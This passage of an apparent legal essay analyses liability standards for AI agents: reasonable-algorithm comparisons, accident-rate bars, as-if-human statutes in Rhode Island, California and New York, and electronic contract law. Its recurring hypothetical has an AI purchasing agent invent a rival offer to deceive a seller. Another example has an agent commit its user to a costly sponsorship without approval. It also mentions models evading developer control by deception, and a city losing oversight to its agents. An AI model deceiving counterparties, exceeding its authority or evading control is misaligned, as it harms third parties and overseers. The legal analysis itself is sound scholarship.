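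When the defendant's driver is a computer, the court would compare it with other computers, for instance a self-driving Audi with self-driving Volvos. Abbott mentions three possible standards: the industry's customary technology, its average and its safest. He does not choose between them. Suppose the five systems on the market stop in 80, 100, 120, 120 and 130 feet. The most common distance is 120 feet, the average is 110 and the best is 80. A new car that stops in 115 feet would meet the customary standard and fail the other two. If the safest system sets the standard, every other manufacturer is negligent whenever that system would have avoided the accident.

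Abbott expects the comparison to be fairly easy because computers largely follow fixed rules, so an expert can say what a computer would have done. This works better for braking than for negotiating. If an expert gave another purchasing agent the same files and reran the negotiation a hundred times, the agent might invent a rival offer in seven of them. The expert could report that rate, but the court would still have to decide what a reasonable computer would have done.

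Applying the standard to people also has a drawback. Ashton accepts that stricter treatment of human drivers could save lives, but sees no such benefit in fields such as exchange trading, where the only effect might be that people lose their jobs. A purchasing clerk could similarly lose their job for overlooking one page in 4,000.

### Algorithms judged by other algorithms

In a 2021 article, Chagal-Feferkorn concludes that the reasonableness standard is generally compatible with algorithms that learn for themselves, and proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard that judges could apply. This standard accounts for the differences between human and algorithmic decisions, partly to avoid discouraging useful new technology. Software would then be compared with neither a person nor simply the best machine on the market. The difficulty is deciding which differences should count. Expecting software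 to read quickly seems fair. But if the standard also excused a weakness common to language models, such as making up facts, it would give software the allowance that the court in *Vaughan* refused to give a human being.

*Truthful AI* (2021) describes how evaluators could judge whether a false statement was negligent. They would compare it with what other AI systems, designed for similar purposes, say in as similar a situation as possible, taking into account all the information that the system that made it could easily have accessed. To apply this comparison to the purchasing agent, an expert could give ten other agents the seller's messages, the buyer's files and the instruction to get the lowest price. If only one of the ten claimed to have a rival offer, that would be good evidence that the purchasing agent fell below the standard.

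If nine of the ten agents made the same false claim, the purchasing agent would look normal, and the seller would lose because lying had become the industry's usual practice. The danger is greater if many products run on the same few models, since ten agents built on one model are hardly independent points of comparison. Comparing the purchasing agent with an honest human buyer avoids this problem.

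### A bar that moves

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, argues for comparing an AI system with a group that includes both humans and algorithms. The system would be negligent if it caused injury more often than all actors, human and AI together, who engage in the same type of conduct. He argues that humans alone set too low a standard, because AI can and should outperform them at many tasks, and that many fields have too few algorithms for a meaningful comparison with algorithms alone.

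For driving, the combined rate is an average weighted by distance. If humans drive a share *h* of all miles, the bar is

bar = *h* × (human accident rate) + (1 − *h*) × (AI accident rate).

Suppose humans drive 90 million miles with 2.0 accidents per million miles, and AI systems drive 10 million miles with 1.0. Humans have 180 accidents and AI systems have 10, so the bar is the combined average of 1.9 per million miles. A small new system with a rate of 1.2 passes. Years later, humans drive 10 million miles and AI systems drive 90 million, with the same accident rates as before. Humans now have 20 accidents and AI systems have 90, so the bar drops to 1.1, and the system fails even though its rate is still 1.2.

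Diamantis regards this tightening as an advantage, because AI must meet a higher standard as algorithms improve and spread. He says the standard encourages firms to release "all and only" the algorithms that make people safer overall. The example suggests otherwise. With the bar at 1.1, a system at 1.2 would make the roads safer if it replaced human drivers at 2.0, but the firm would be liable for its accidents. With the bar at 1.9, a system at 1.8 would pass even if it replaced other AI systems at 1.0. Whether a system makes the roads safer depends on whose driving it replaces, which the combined rate does not take into account.

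Liability also changes abruptly at the bar. In a 2024 interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis agreed that a firm would escape liability even if its self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone, provided the AI caused fewer accidents than the baseline. If the AI did worse than the baseline, the firm would be liable for the accidents it caused. Suppose the bar is 1.9 accidents per million miles and a system drives ten million miles. If it causes 18 accidents, the firm pays for none of them, but if it causes 20, the firm pays for all of them. Chance could easily make that difference, because a count of around 19 typically varies by about four in either direction.

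Under ordinary negligence law, a driver with an excellent record is still liable to the one pedestrian she carelessly runs over. Diamantis's rule would deny that pedestrian compensation if the driver were a machine with a good enough record, so it is closer to a licensing test than to a judgment about a particular accident.

### The careful and competent driver

The human half of Diamantis's average includes drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers. Suppose careful people drive 80 per cent of human miles and have 1.25 accidents per million miles, while everyone else drives the remaining 20 per cent and has 5.0. The human average is then 2.0. An AI system with 1.8 accidents per million miles is safer than that average and the 1.9 bar, but less safe than a careful person.

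Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* makes this objection to benchmarks based on the average driver, and describes a stricter benchmark that the robotaxi company Waymo also uses. Waymo compares its software with a hypothetical human driver who is unimpaired and always watches the road. This driver is closer to negligence law's reasonable person than the average driver is.

The United Kingdom has also chosen a good driver as its model. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase is close to the existing test for careless driving, under which driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles.

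Ministers and regulators set this level and use it to decide which vehicles may go on the road, but not who pays after a crash. Under an earlier Act, from 2018, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer generally compensates the victim first and can then claim against whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software drove carelessly.

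Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027. "Careful and competent" may be hard to turn into something engineers can measure. A 2022 study of self-driving vehicles by the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation identified significant policy issues but, according to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety*, did not directly offer a framework for deciding whether a particular vehicle was safe enough.

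### What an accident rate cannot show

Driving is the easiest case for a standard based on rates, but even there the rarest harms take a long time to measure. The United States had 1.19 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. At that rate, a driverless fleet that had never killed anyone would have to cover about 250 million miles before statisticians could be 95 per cent confident that it was safer.

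Injuries are more common, so they can be compared sooner. Over more than 220 million driverless miles, Waymo reported 94 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human benchmarks in the same cities (Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer*, 2026). If those figures hold, its cars would easily pass Diamantis's test for injuries.

A vehicle with a good safety record can still be dangerous. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* warns that a software update can make a vehicle dangerous after it has built up a good record, and that a low overall death rate does not rule out "risk hot spots". Autonomous vehicles could halve total deaths and still hit more wheelchair users than human drivers do. A count of accidents also gives a dented bumper the same weight as a broken spine. Ashton makes a similar point about judging reasonable behaviour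 by a single level of risk, since a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking a window is very different from a 0.5 per cent chance of killing someone.

The figures that Diamantis's test needs may not exist outside driving. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) notes that no system yet tracks the harms AI causes, so the reported cases are only a minimum. Courts would also need a unit to replace the mile. Suppose a human buyer sends five messages per negotiation, 2 per cent of them false, while an AI agent sends 40, of which 0.5 per cent are false. The human then averages 0.1 false messages per negotiation and the agent 0.2. The agent would pass the test if courts measured falsehoods per message, but fail if they measured them per negotiation.

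The bigger problem for the seller is that a rate measures carelessness over many acts and can't be used to tell whether one act was deliberate. Suppose one purchasing agent misreads old quotations, another invents offers, and each gives a false competitor's price in one negotiation out of 100. If human buyers do so in three out of 100, both agents pass Diamantis's test, and under that test a seller who lost $15,000 recovers nothing from either company. A human clerk accused of fraud could not defend himself by showing that his colleagues lied more often.

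The direction of an agent's errors can be better evidence of purpose than their rate. An agent that misread prices at random would sometimes quote a competitor's price that was too high, which would weaken its own side's bargaining position. If 95 of an agent's 100 false prices were too low, a court would have some reason to suspect a purpose. But old quotations tend to be lower than current ones, so innocent misreadings might also be mostly too low.

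Abbott acknowledges in a footnote that his standard concerns the wrongful act, not the guilty mind. Rane asks what "intent" could mean for a model but does not answer the question. A legislature could replace the mental element in fraud with either standard, as Ayres and Balkin's duty of reasonableness would, but failing to meet a standard of care does not prove a lie.

### Four duties for a "Reasonable Agent"

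The "Reasonable Agent" standard in *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) depends on whether the developer built certain safeguards into the system, not on how the agent's behaviour compares with anyone else's. One of the examples behind it, from a March 2026 *New York Times* report, is that of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

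The standard imposes four duties. Before any high-risk action, the agent must describe the action and get the user's confirmation. When it gives advice that someone might rely on for an important decision, it must show its sources and how uncertain it is. During a long task, it must check periodically that it is still pursuing what the user asked for. The developer or deployer, depending on which one controls the recording, must keep a log that would reveal tampering. An agent that followed the first duty would have woken Heyneman up or waited until morning.

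Yao prefers to test design features because most judges and juries lack the expertise to say whether an AI system's output was reasonable. An expert can tell from the code, the interface and the logs whether a confirmation step exists. Yao admits that nobody has tested the framework against real judgments, and that users may come to approve everything out of habit.

The duties mostly protect the user, not the seller. Yao counts an action as high-risk if it affects a third party, which on a literal reading includes every message the purchasing agent sends. An agent that asked permission for every message would save little time. But if the company limited confirmation to payments and contracts, the message about the $80,000 offer would go out unchecked. The third duty is more useful here because Yao's examples include verifying a source before making a factual claim. Yao requires only "proportionate"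 checks, however, so a court would still have to decide how much checking was reasonable.

Confirmation could also help the seller. If a manager read and approved the message knowing there was no rival offer, a human would have the knowledge that fraud requires, and the seller would have an ordinary case against the company. Without such approval, the seller would probably lose if the agent had every safeguard, as under Ayres and Balkin's duty of reasonableness. Whether the developer was negligent in other ways depends on its own conduct.

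### Agents with no human counterpart

Comparing an AI agent with a person assumes that some person does roughly what the agent does. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan notes that a foundation model, the general-purpose kind on which most current agents run, can serve as a speaker, a tool or an agent in commercial, social, military and political settings. No one has a job that broad, so asking what a reasonable person in the model's position would do may seem pointless.

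A court has to judge only the task that caused the harm, so the person it compares an AI agent with does not need the agent's other abilities, such as writing software or translating Portuguese. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* quotes Matt Bergman, a lawyer who represents over 4,000 clients in litigation over harms linked to social media, on a chatbot linked to the suicide of a 14-year-old. He said that an adult who had similar encounters with a minor "would probably be in jail for child abuse". In the same way, a court can compare an AI purchasing agent with a human buyer even if the underlying model also gives medical advice.

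This reply fails when no person could do the task. Suppose a company's agent negotiates with 10,000 sellers at once and uses each seller's answers to estimate the lowest price the others would accept. Every message may be true, and a human buyer could have sent any one of them. But no human buyer could have run the whole campaign, so there is no human custom for judging whether it is fair.

A court could compare the agent with other AI agents, as *Truthful AI* suggests, if enough of them do the same task. Diamantis's combined rate is meant for fields with few comparable algorithms, but it relies on including humans who do the task in the average. If one company's agent is the only actor of any kind doing the task, the combined rate is that agent's own injury rate. The agent can't exceed its own rate, so it can never be negligent, however much harm it does. A court would then need a test of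 the system's design, such as Yao's, or strict liability, which doesn't require comparison with a reasonable actor.

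## Statutes that treat AI conduct as if a human had done it

A legislature can avoid the question of what an AI agent intended by treating the agent's conduct as wrongful if it would have been a crime or civil wrong had a human done it. Two Rhode Island bills would have used this as-if-human test to make developers compensate victims. California and New York use it to describe disasters that developers must plan for and report.

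### What a developer would pay for

The earlier Rhode Island bill, H 5224, is the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025). Its lead sponsor, Representative Lauren Carson, introduced a revised version in February 2026 as H 8052, also titled *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026).

The 2026 bill makes developers liable for injuries that an AI system causes by conduct that, "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind", would amount to negligence, an intentional tort or a crime. They are liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised". The bill does not cover defamation, so it would not help someone whom a chatbot falsely accused.

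This is strict liability only in the sense that the developer's care is irrelevant. The system's behaviour must still be faulty by human standards. Suppose a delivery robot hits a child who runs out from behind a van. The developer owes nothing if no careful person could have stopped in time, but must pay if the robot was going too fast, even after years of testing. An employer is liable in much the same way when a clerk does wrong at work. Rose (2026), a member of a Rhode Island privacy group, made that comparison in testimony for the bill. A victim can already sue a careless AI vendor for negligence, though, so Rose went too far in claiming that a vendor can't currently be sued even for harm that is entirely its fault.

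The phrase "adult human of sound mind" stops a developer from arguing that its system was immature or confused. In the lawn chair case, Brian Dailey's age affected what he could have known, but a court applying this bill to a robot that moved a chair would ask what an adult would have known. The bill does not specify the imagined adult's other characteristics, such as whether they have a medical licence. Treating patients without one is a crime, so if the imagined adult has no licence, medical software could be committing a crime every time it treats someone, however well it does so.

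The developer is liable for the system's wrongful behaviour only if that behaviour was "neither intended nor a consequence of negligence" on the part of the user or an intermediary. An intermediary is anyone who fine-tuned the system (trained it further) or "scaffolded" it (built software around it that lets it use tools and carry out tasks). The sponsors assumed that a user at fault would already be liable. According to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), a press release about the first version, current law leaves a gap when the system's programming causes harm and the user was neither malicious nor careless. Victims then have little hope of recovering from the user and would struggle to prove that the developer was negligent.

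The revision changed the bill a good deal:

| | H 5224 (2025) | H 8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train, and versions of them | Any AI system |
| Who can claim | People who were not using the model | Anyone injured |
| Developer escapes if a user or intermediary | Intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | Intended the conduct or caused it by negligence |
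| Reach of the developer's two defences | The new strict liability only | All liability, including under common law and existing statutes |

The new wording about users closes a gap that could leave an injured person without compensation. Suppose a hospital knows that its scheduling agent occasionally books the wrong operation, so it has a nurse check every booking, but the nurse misses one error. Under the 2025 text, the developer is not liable because the hospital could have anticipated the error, and the patient may recover nothing because the hospital took reasonable care. Under the 2026 text, the developer is liable if a human scheduler who made the same error would have been negligent.

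### How the presumed mental state works

Intentional torts require a mental state, so both bills include a rebuttable presumption. If a natural person who took similar actions "under similar circumstances" would probably have had the relevant mental state, the jury presumes that the AI system had it too. The developer can try to rebut this with evidence, but the presumption stands unless the evidence persuades the jury otherwise, even if the jurors can't decide.

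Both versions also provide that it is not a defence "that artificial intelligence systems are incapable of having mental states". Ayres and Balkin's presumption needs the same rule but lacks it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) concerns a bill that prohibits a different defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill does not supply a mental element that the claim requires.

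The Rhode Island presumption is better than Ayres and Balkin's in other ways too. It covers any relevant mental state, including knowledge that a statement was false, whereas theirs covers only consequences. It also doesn't turn accidents into intentional wrongs. A warehouse worker who hits a colleague he didn't see usually didn't mean to, so a jury would not presume that a robot with a badly placed sensor meant to hit someone. The robot's developer might still be liable for negligence.

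A developer can still offer evidence about the particular event, such as a log showing that the agent relied on an old document. The bill's bar is harder to apply when an expert testifies that language models fill in plausible details without aiming at anything. The bill excludes this argument if the expert means that no AI system ever aims at anything, but the argument should be allowed if the expert means that this model often invents details and probably did so here. A judge would have to separate the two claims, which the expert might make in the same sentence.

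The main weakness of the presumption is that it is based on what conduct shows about people. Suppose that 90 of every 100 human buyers who quote a precise rival price with nothing to support it are lying. Of every 100 AI agents that do this, only 50 are trying to deceive, and the other 50 have filled in a missing detail. The presumption applies because of the human figure. The developer could then prove the figure for agents, but a jury that thinks a lie and an error equally likely isn't persuaded either way, so the presumption stands. If only 30 of every 100 agents were trying to deceive, the developer should win. This seems a fair way to handle the uncertainty, because a developer can measure how often its models make things up more easily than a victim can.

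The presumption applies to "any torts", but the bills also impose liability for conduct that would be a crime. A plaintiff who relies on a crime would therefore have to show its mental element without the presumption, or argue that the as-if-human test already supplies it. The same conduct is usually also a tort, so a careful lawyer would plead the tort.

### Two defences that do more than they seem to

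A developer has a defence if it proves that its system met the standard of care for humans "who perform the same function". The developer also has a defence if the injury resulted from a "capabilities failure", where the system fell short of what the user expected but a human who behaved the same way would have committed no wrong.

Neither defence adds much protection against the new strict liability. A developer is strictly liable only if a human would have committed a wrong, and if a jury finds that a human would have been negligent, the system can hardly have met the human standard of care. The defences were therefore close to redundant in the 2025 bill, which allowed them only against strict liability.

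The 2026 bill calls these defences "absolute" and extends them to liability under common law and existing statutes. Suppose hospital software misses a tumour that a rival product reliably detects but no radiologist would have seen. Suppose also that the developer skipped a round of testing that would have revealed the problem. At present, the patient can sue for careless design or a defective product. Under H 8052, the developer could defeat the claim by showing that the software did as well as a careful radiologist. The bill would leave this patient worse off, although its official explanation mentions only a new right to sue.

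A drafting error makes even that uncertain. The defences apply to a "covered model", which the 2025 bill defined by size and cost but the 2026 bill leaves undefined. A court would probably read the term as any AI system, but a plaintiff could argue that the defences protect only the very large models that the earlier bill covered, or nobody.

### The purchasing agent under the 2026 bill

Suppose the seller sues the developer over the invented $80,000 offer. The firm that trained the model is a developer. The buying company is also a developer if it fine-tuned the model on its past negotiations, even slightly.

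The seller must show an injury. H 5224 required harm that would support an ordinary negligence claim, and courts often reject such claims for purely financial loss. The 2026 text covers "all injuries" without defining them, which helps the seller, but the developer would still argue that paying too high a discount isn't an injury.

The next step is to compare the agent with a human clerk. In the log, the agent searched for other suppliers, found none with stock, claimed a rival offer and then invented a name for the rival. A clerk who had done this would have known that the offer did not exist and would have wanted the seller to believe it did. The presumption therefore supplies both mental elements of fraud, and nothing in the log would help the developer rebut it. If the agent had instead misread an old quotation, a jury would be less likely to presume fraud, because a clerk could have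 made the same mistake honestly. The seller would then have to rely on negligence, which is poorly suited to statements a buyer makes while bargaining.

If the seller has the incriminating log, its main difficulty is the buying company's conduct. The developer is liable only if the user was not at fault, so the seller would presumably have to prove, from the company's own records, that the company was not negligent. Here the company told the agent only to get the lowest price, and nobody checked the agent's messages. If that carelessness led to the lie, the developer pays nothing.

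The seller would then have to sue the company. But carelessness is not fraud, and H 8052 does not make users liable for what their agents do. The sponsors assume that a careless user is already liable to the victim, which is true for a physical injury, where ordinary negligence law applies, but often not for a financial loss caused by a lie. The company's carelessness could therefore defeat the seller's claim against the developer without making the company itself liable.

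If the company had been careful, the developer would owe the seller $15,000. The company would keep the discount unless another rule, perhaps in contract law, took it away. A better version of the bill would make the developer and a careless user jointly liable, so that the user's fault could not leave the victim without compensation.

### The objections from business

TechNet, an association of technology companies, opposed both versions. Gilrein (2026), its executive director for the Northeast, wrote that liability regardless of care "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures". This is mostly wrong, because a developer that pays for every such injury saves money whenever a precaution costs less than the injuries it prevents. Gilrein also called the two defences narrow but did not mention that they would defeat claims under existing law, an effect developers should welcome.

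His objection about open models is stronger. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot watch what people do with it, withdraw it or charge them for the risk. The developer would still be liable for a stranger's use of the model if the stranger was careful. Some developers would probably stop publishing models. Whether that would be a loss depends on how dangerous the models are, which the letter doesn't discuss.

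Gilrein objected to the presumed mental state, arguing that AI systems "do not possess intent, knowledge, or purpose" and only generate outputs from statistical patterns. But the bill uses a human's likely mental state to decide who should bear a loss, which does not require AI systems to have minds. He also argued that there is no human standard of care for a general-purpose model, but under the bill only the function the model was performing when it caused the injury matters.

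In the previous year's letter, Gilrein (2025) complained that the bill did not define "user of the model", so it was unclear whether this meant deployers, consumers or both. The 2026 version still doesn't define it. In the purchasing case, the buying company is clearly the user. But if a travel agency offers a booking agent to its customers, either the agency or the customer could be the user, and the developer avoids liability only if the one who legally counts as the user was careless.

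The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), a group of local business associations, argued that whoever controls a step in an AI system's development should be responsible for that step. A developer can see little of how customers use its model, while a deployer can monitor it and plan for the risks. This is a good reason to make careless deployers pay, and the bill already excuses the developer when a deployer's carelessness caused the harm. The argument is weaker when the deployer did everything it reasonably could, because somebody innocent then has to bear the loss, and a developer can at least spread it across its customers through its prices.

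The coalition's letter still described a bill limited to "certain" models and harm to "non-users", but H 8052 had dropped both limits. Wayland (2026), in *Memorandum in Opposition to Rhode Island HB 8052*, objected on behalf of PRA Group, a debt buyer, that the bill was not strictly limited to the AI industry. She asked legislators to confine it to high-risk uses such as frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. A collection agency that fine-tunes a small model on its own letters would indeed be a developer under the 2026 text.

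Neither bill got out of committee, so no court has had to apply the presumption. The House Judiciary Committee recommended holding H 5224 for further study in February 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025). It did the same with H 8052 on 26 March 2026, the last action listed in BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). The legislature ended its 2026 session on 11 June (Ogletree Deakins, 2026).

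### Crimes that define a disaster

The as-if-human test has had more success in statutes that do not provide for compensation. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (Senate Bill 1047, 2024) used it to define a "critical harm". One kind of critical harm was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and whose conduct "would, if committed by a human, constitute a crime" requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence".

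The definition triggered duties before any harm occurred. A developer of a very large model had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, be able to shut the model down, and refrain from releasing it if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable such harm. The Attorney General could sue, and a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety carried a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the maximum would be $10 million, then $30 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

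The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) argued against H 5224 by quoting the veto message for SB 1047, which it called "similar legislation." The bills share definitions of large models, but SB 1047 would have regulated how developers prepare for catastrophes, while H 5224 would have let the victim of an ordinary accident sue.

California's replacement, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its definition of "catastrophic risk", as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in "a single incident". The incident must also involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a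 model's evasion of control by its developer or user, or conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that either is a cyberattack or, "if the conduct had been committed by a human, would constitute" murder, assault, extortion or theft.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing such risks. If a catastrophic risk results in actual harm, the developer must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. SB 53 does not contain SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

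New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same as-if-human wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The amended text from the New York State Senate also requires a published plan, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that it occurred. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act does not give victims a right to sue.

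The crimes these statutes list affect which deaths they cover. Suppose an agent that manages oxygen supplies for a group of hospitals causes 60 deaths. If a human manager would have been guilty of manslaughter for gross carelessness, the deaths fit SB 1047's definition, which included gross negligence. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not list manslaughter. Under those laws, the developer would have to decide, with no presumption to guide it, whether its agent's conduct looked more like murder or a terrible mistake, and it would have a reason to call it a mistake. Both laws separately cover a loss of control that causes death or injury, so the developer might still have to report the deaths. But that provision may not apply, because an agent can make a fatal mistake while still under control.

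The purchasing agent's lie resembles theft by false pretence, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act both mention. At $15,000 per seller, 66,667 sellers would have to lose money before the total exceeded the $1 billion threshold, and a developer could argue that so many separate negotiations are not "a single incident". SB 1047's clause did not contain that phrase and set the threshold at $500 million, so 33,334 sellers would have been enough.

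### As if human, or duties of its own?

In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) calls a test that depends on an imagined human the fictive approach. O'Keefe, the lead author of *Law-Following AI*, wants developers to design agents that refuse to break the law for their principals. But the law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent isn't one, so telling an agent to obey the law is "a bit like saying" that cows should obey it. Under the fictive approach, an agent breaks the law if it does something that would have been illegal for a human. Under the actual approach, the law places duties on the agent itself, without necessarily giving it any rights.

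O'Keefe sees the appeal of the fictive approach, since it doesn't require a new legal category and probably matches what people mean when they say a chatbot infringed copyright. Lawyers already reason this way about immunity. The King of England may be immune from prosecution, but people can still discuss whether his conduct would otherwise have been unlawful.

His strongest argument for the actual approach is that agents will increasingly do things no human could. They may copy themselves and delegate work to the copies, talk to hundreds of people at once, erase their own memories, or predict almost perfectly what another copy is thinking. A judge would then have to imagine a human doing something impossible and decide whether it was legal.

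The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements between rivals to fix prices. Suppose two competing shops use agents that run on the same model. Each agent correctly predicts that the other will raise its price to $50 if it does the same, so both charge $50 without exchanging a message. Two human managers who separately chose the same price would generally have made no illegal agreement. But human managers can't predict each other this well, and their uncertainty is part of what keeps prices down. The as-if-human test would probably clear the agents because it compares them with people who lack the predictive ability that led to the higher price.

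Even if Congress took the actual approach and placed the Sherman Act's existing duties on AI agents, a court in this case would still have to decide whether two copies of a model can make an agreement. O'Keefe argues that courts could then develop a rule for AI agents directly, for example by deciding when to treat several copies as one actor. That is an advantage, but he goes too far in calling the actual approach "simpler". It requires a new kind of legal actor and new rules for it, while the fictive approach works tolerably well for an agent that buys equipment by email.

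O'Keefe also argues that the fictive approach cannot accommodate laws that apply only to AI, since no human could break them. The California and New York statutes show one way to address this problem. A human employee who evades his employer's control has not usually committed a crime, so legislators listed a model's evasion of control separately. They also placed the resulting duties on developers, who are already legal persons. O'Keefe's argument is strongest for his own purpose of telling an agent what it must refuse to do.

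Employers' liability for employees' wrongs raises a related difficulty, because the employee must have committed a wrong. O'Keefe thinks a court can truly say that an AI agent has committed a wrong only under the actual approach, though he accepts that a court could extend the fiction to this rule too. The Rhode Island bills avoid the problem by making the developer directly liable for AI conduct that would have been wrongful if a human had done it.

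### Lawful acts that add up

Under the as-if-human test, AI conduct also creates no liability if it would be lawful for a human. This is usually sensible for compensation, since people don't normally owe damages for lawful behaviour, but it seriously limits the test's usefulness for keeping people in control of important decisions.

A hypothetical city uses AI agents to draft its budget, rank contractors and screen benefit claims. Its forty officials can each properly review five recommendations a day, or 200 in total. When the agents make 400 recommendations a day, the officials review half of them. At 10,000 a day, they review 2 per cent and approve the rest unread. After a few years, nobody at city hall can prepare a budget without the agents, so a council that rejects a draft cannot write its own replacement.

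No agent has done anything that would be wrong for a human, since a human adviser who gives good advice and takes on more work with permission breaks no law. The Rhode Island bills would not apply, because there is no wrongful conduct and probably no injury. There is also no crime or single incident, so the city's loss of control is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

Human law sometimes punishes a series of acts that would each be harmless alone. Repeatedly waiting outside someone's house can be stalking, and splitting a large cash deposit into small ones to avoid a reporting rule is a federal crime. The as-if-human test applies these rules to AI agents. But the rules require a course of conduct by one person, or by people acting together, and often a particular purpose. If a thousand unrelated employers each let an agent choose whom to interview, people may lose most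 of their say over who gets hired even though nobody has engaged in such a course of conduct.

The parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act that deal directly with control partly address this kind of case. A developer must report a model that uses deception to evade the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The deception need not have hurt anyone yet or be a crime if a human did it. But the rule covers models that resist control, and the city's agents never did. Officials could have overruled any recommendation, at least while they still had the time and skill to do so. SB 1047 had a broader category of "other grave harms to public safety and security", but it was limited to harms comparable in severity to mass casualties, which would exclude a badly supervised budget.

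A rule for the city would have to address how much it delegates in total. The rule could require officials to decide certain matters themselves, to review a minimum share of the agents' recommendations, or to keep enough trained staff to run the budget process without the agents. As O'Keefe's argument implies, no comparison with a human wrongdoer would produce such a rule. But the agents wouldn't need duties of their own, because the legislature can place the duty on the city.

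## Contracts made by software

Contract law was ascribing intentions to people long before AI agents existed. A person who signs a contract usually can't escape it by proving they never meant to agree. Around 2000, American legislators applied the same approach to software, and judges in Singapore later applied it when a series of trades between computer programs went badly wrong.

### A farm sold on the back of a restaurant bill

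In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia heard the case of a man who said he had been joking when he agreed to sell his farm. W. O. Lucy and A. H. Zehmer had been drinking on December 20, 1952, when Lucy bet that Zehmer wouldn't take $50,000 for the farm. Zehmer wrote an agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant bill, and he and his wife signed it. He later testified that he had been "high as a Georgia pine", that he only wanted Lucy to admit he didn't have the money, and that he had whispered to his wife that it was a joke.

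The judges doubted that Zehmer had been joking, but held that it would not matter if he had been. The two men had discussed the sale for about forty minutes. The document required Zehmer to show good title to the land, and he had rewritten it so that his wife could sign it too. Lucy believed the deal was serious and soon hired a lawyer to check the title. The court therefore ascribed to Zehmer "an intention corresponding to the reasonable meaning of his words and acts".

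Lawyers call this objective assent. A party's unusual private meaning still counts, however, if the other party knows about it. If Lucy had overheard the whisper, he could not have held Zehmer to the sale. So even under an objective test, a court may have to find out what somebody actually knew, which is difficult when a program did the bargaining.

### Deals that no human reviewed

The main American statute on electronic contracts is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. The key rule, in the Massachusetts legislature's *Section 14*, is that two "electronic agents" can make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A program and a human can also make one, as when a shopper orders a book from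 a website.

The drafters wanted to prevent a party from arguing that no contract existed because no human had intended that particular deal. In their view, the intention comes from programming the machine and using it. A bookseller that sets up a website to take orders has decided to sell to whoever orders, so it doesn't need to know about each customer. Gervais and Nay likewise find the necessary intent in the decision to deploy a system for transactions. Ayres and Balkin agree that a principal can't object that it didn't know what its AI agent was doing when the agent made a contract.

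Under the more cautious federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. Other law, mostly the law of agency, determines whether it is. A company that lets software negotiate from a company email address has given sellers reason to think the software is allowed to buy things. Lawyers call this apparent authority. Gervais and Nay think the company should not be able to back out by saying that "the AI went too far".

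Apparent authority has limits, though. Suppose a workshop with six employees tells its agent to buy four lathes and the agent orders 400. A sensible seller would ask someone at the workshop before shipping them.

The drafters of the 1999 Act regarded an electronic agent as a tool that could act only within its programming. But they also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves, and they left courts free to interpret the definition to include them. The Act can therefore cover today's AI agents. It leaves the terms of the contract, and defences such as mistake and misrepresentation, to ordinary contract law.

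### The chatbot and the bereavement fare

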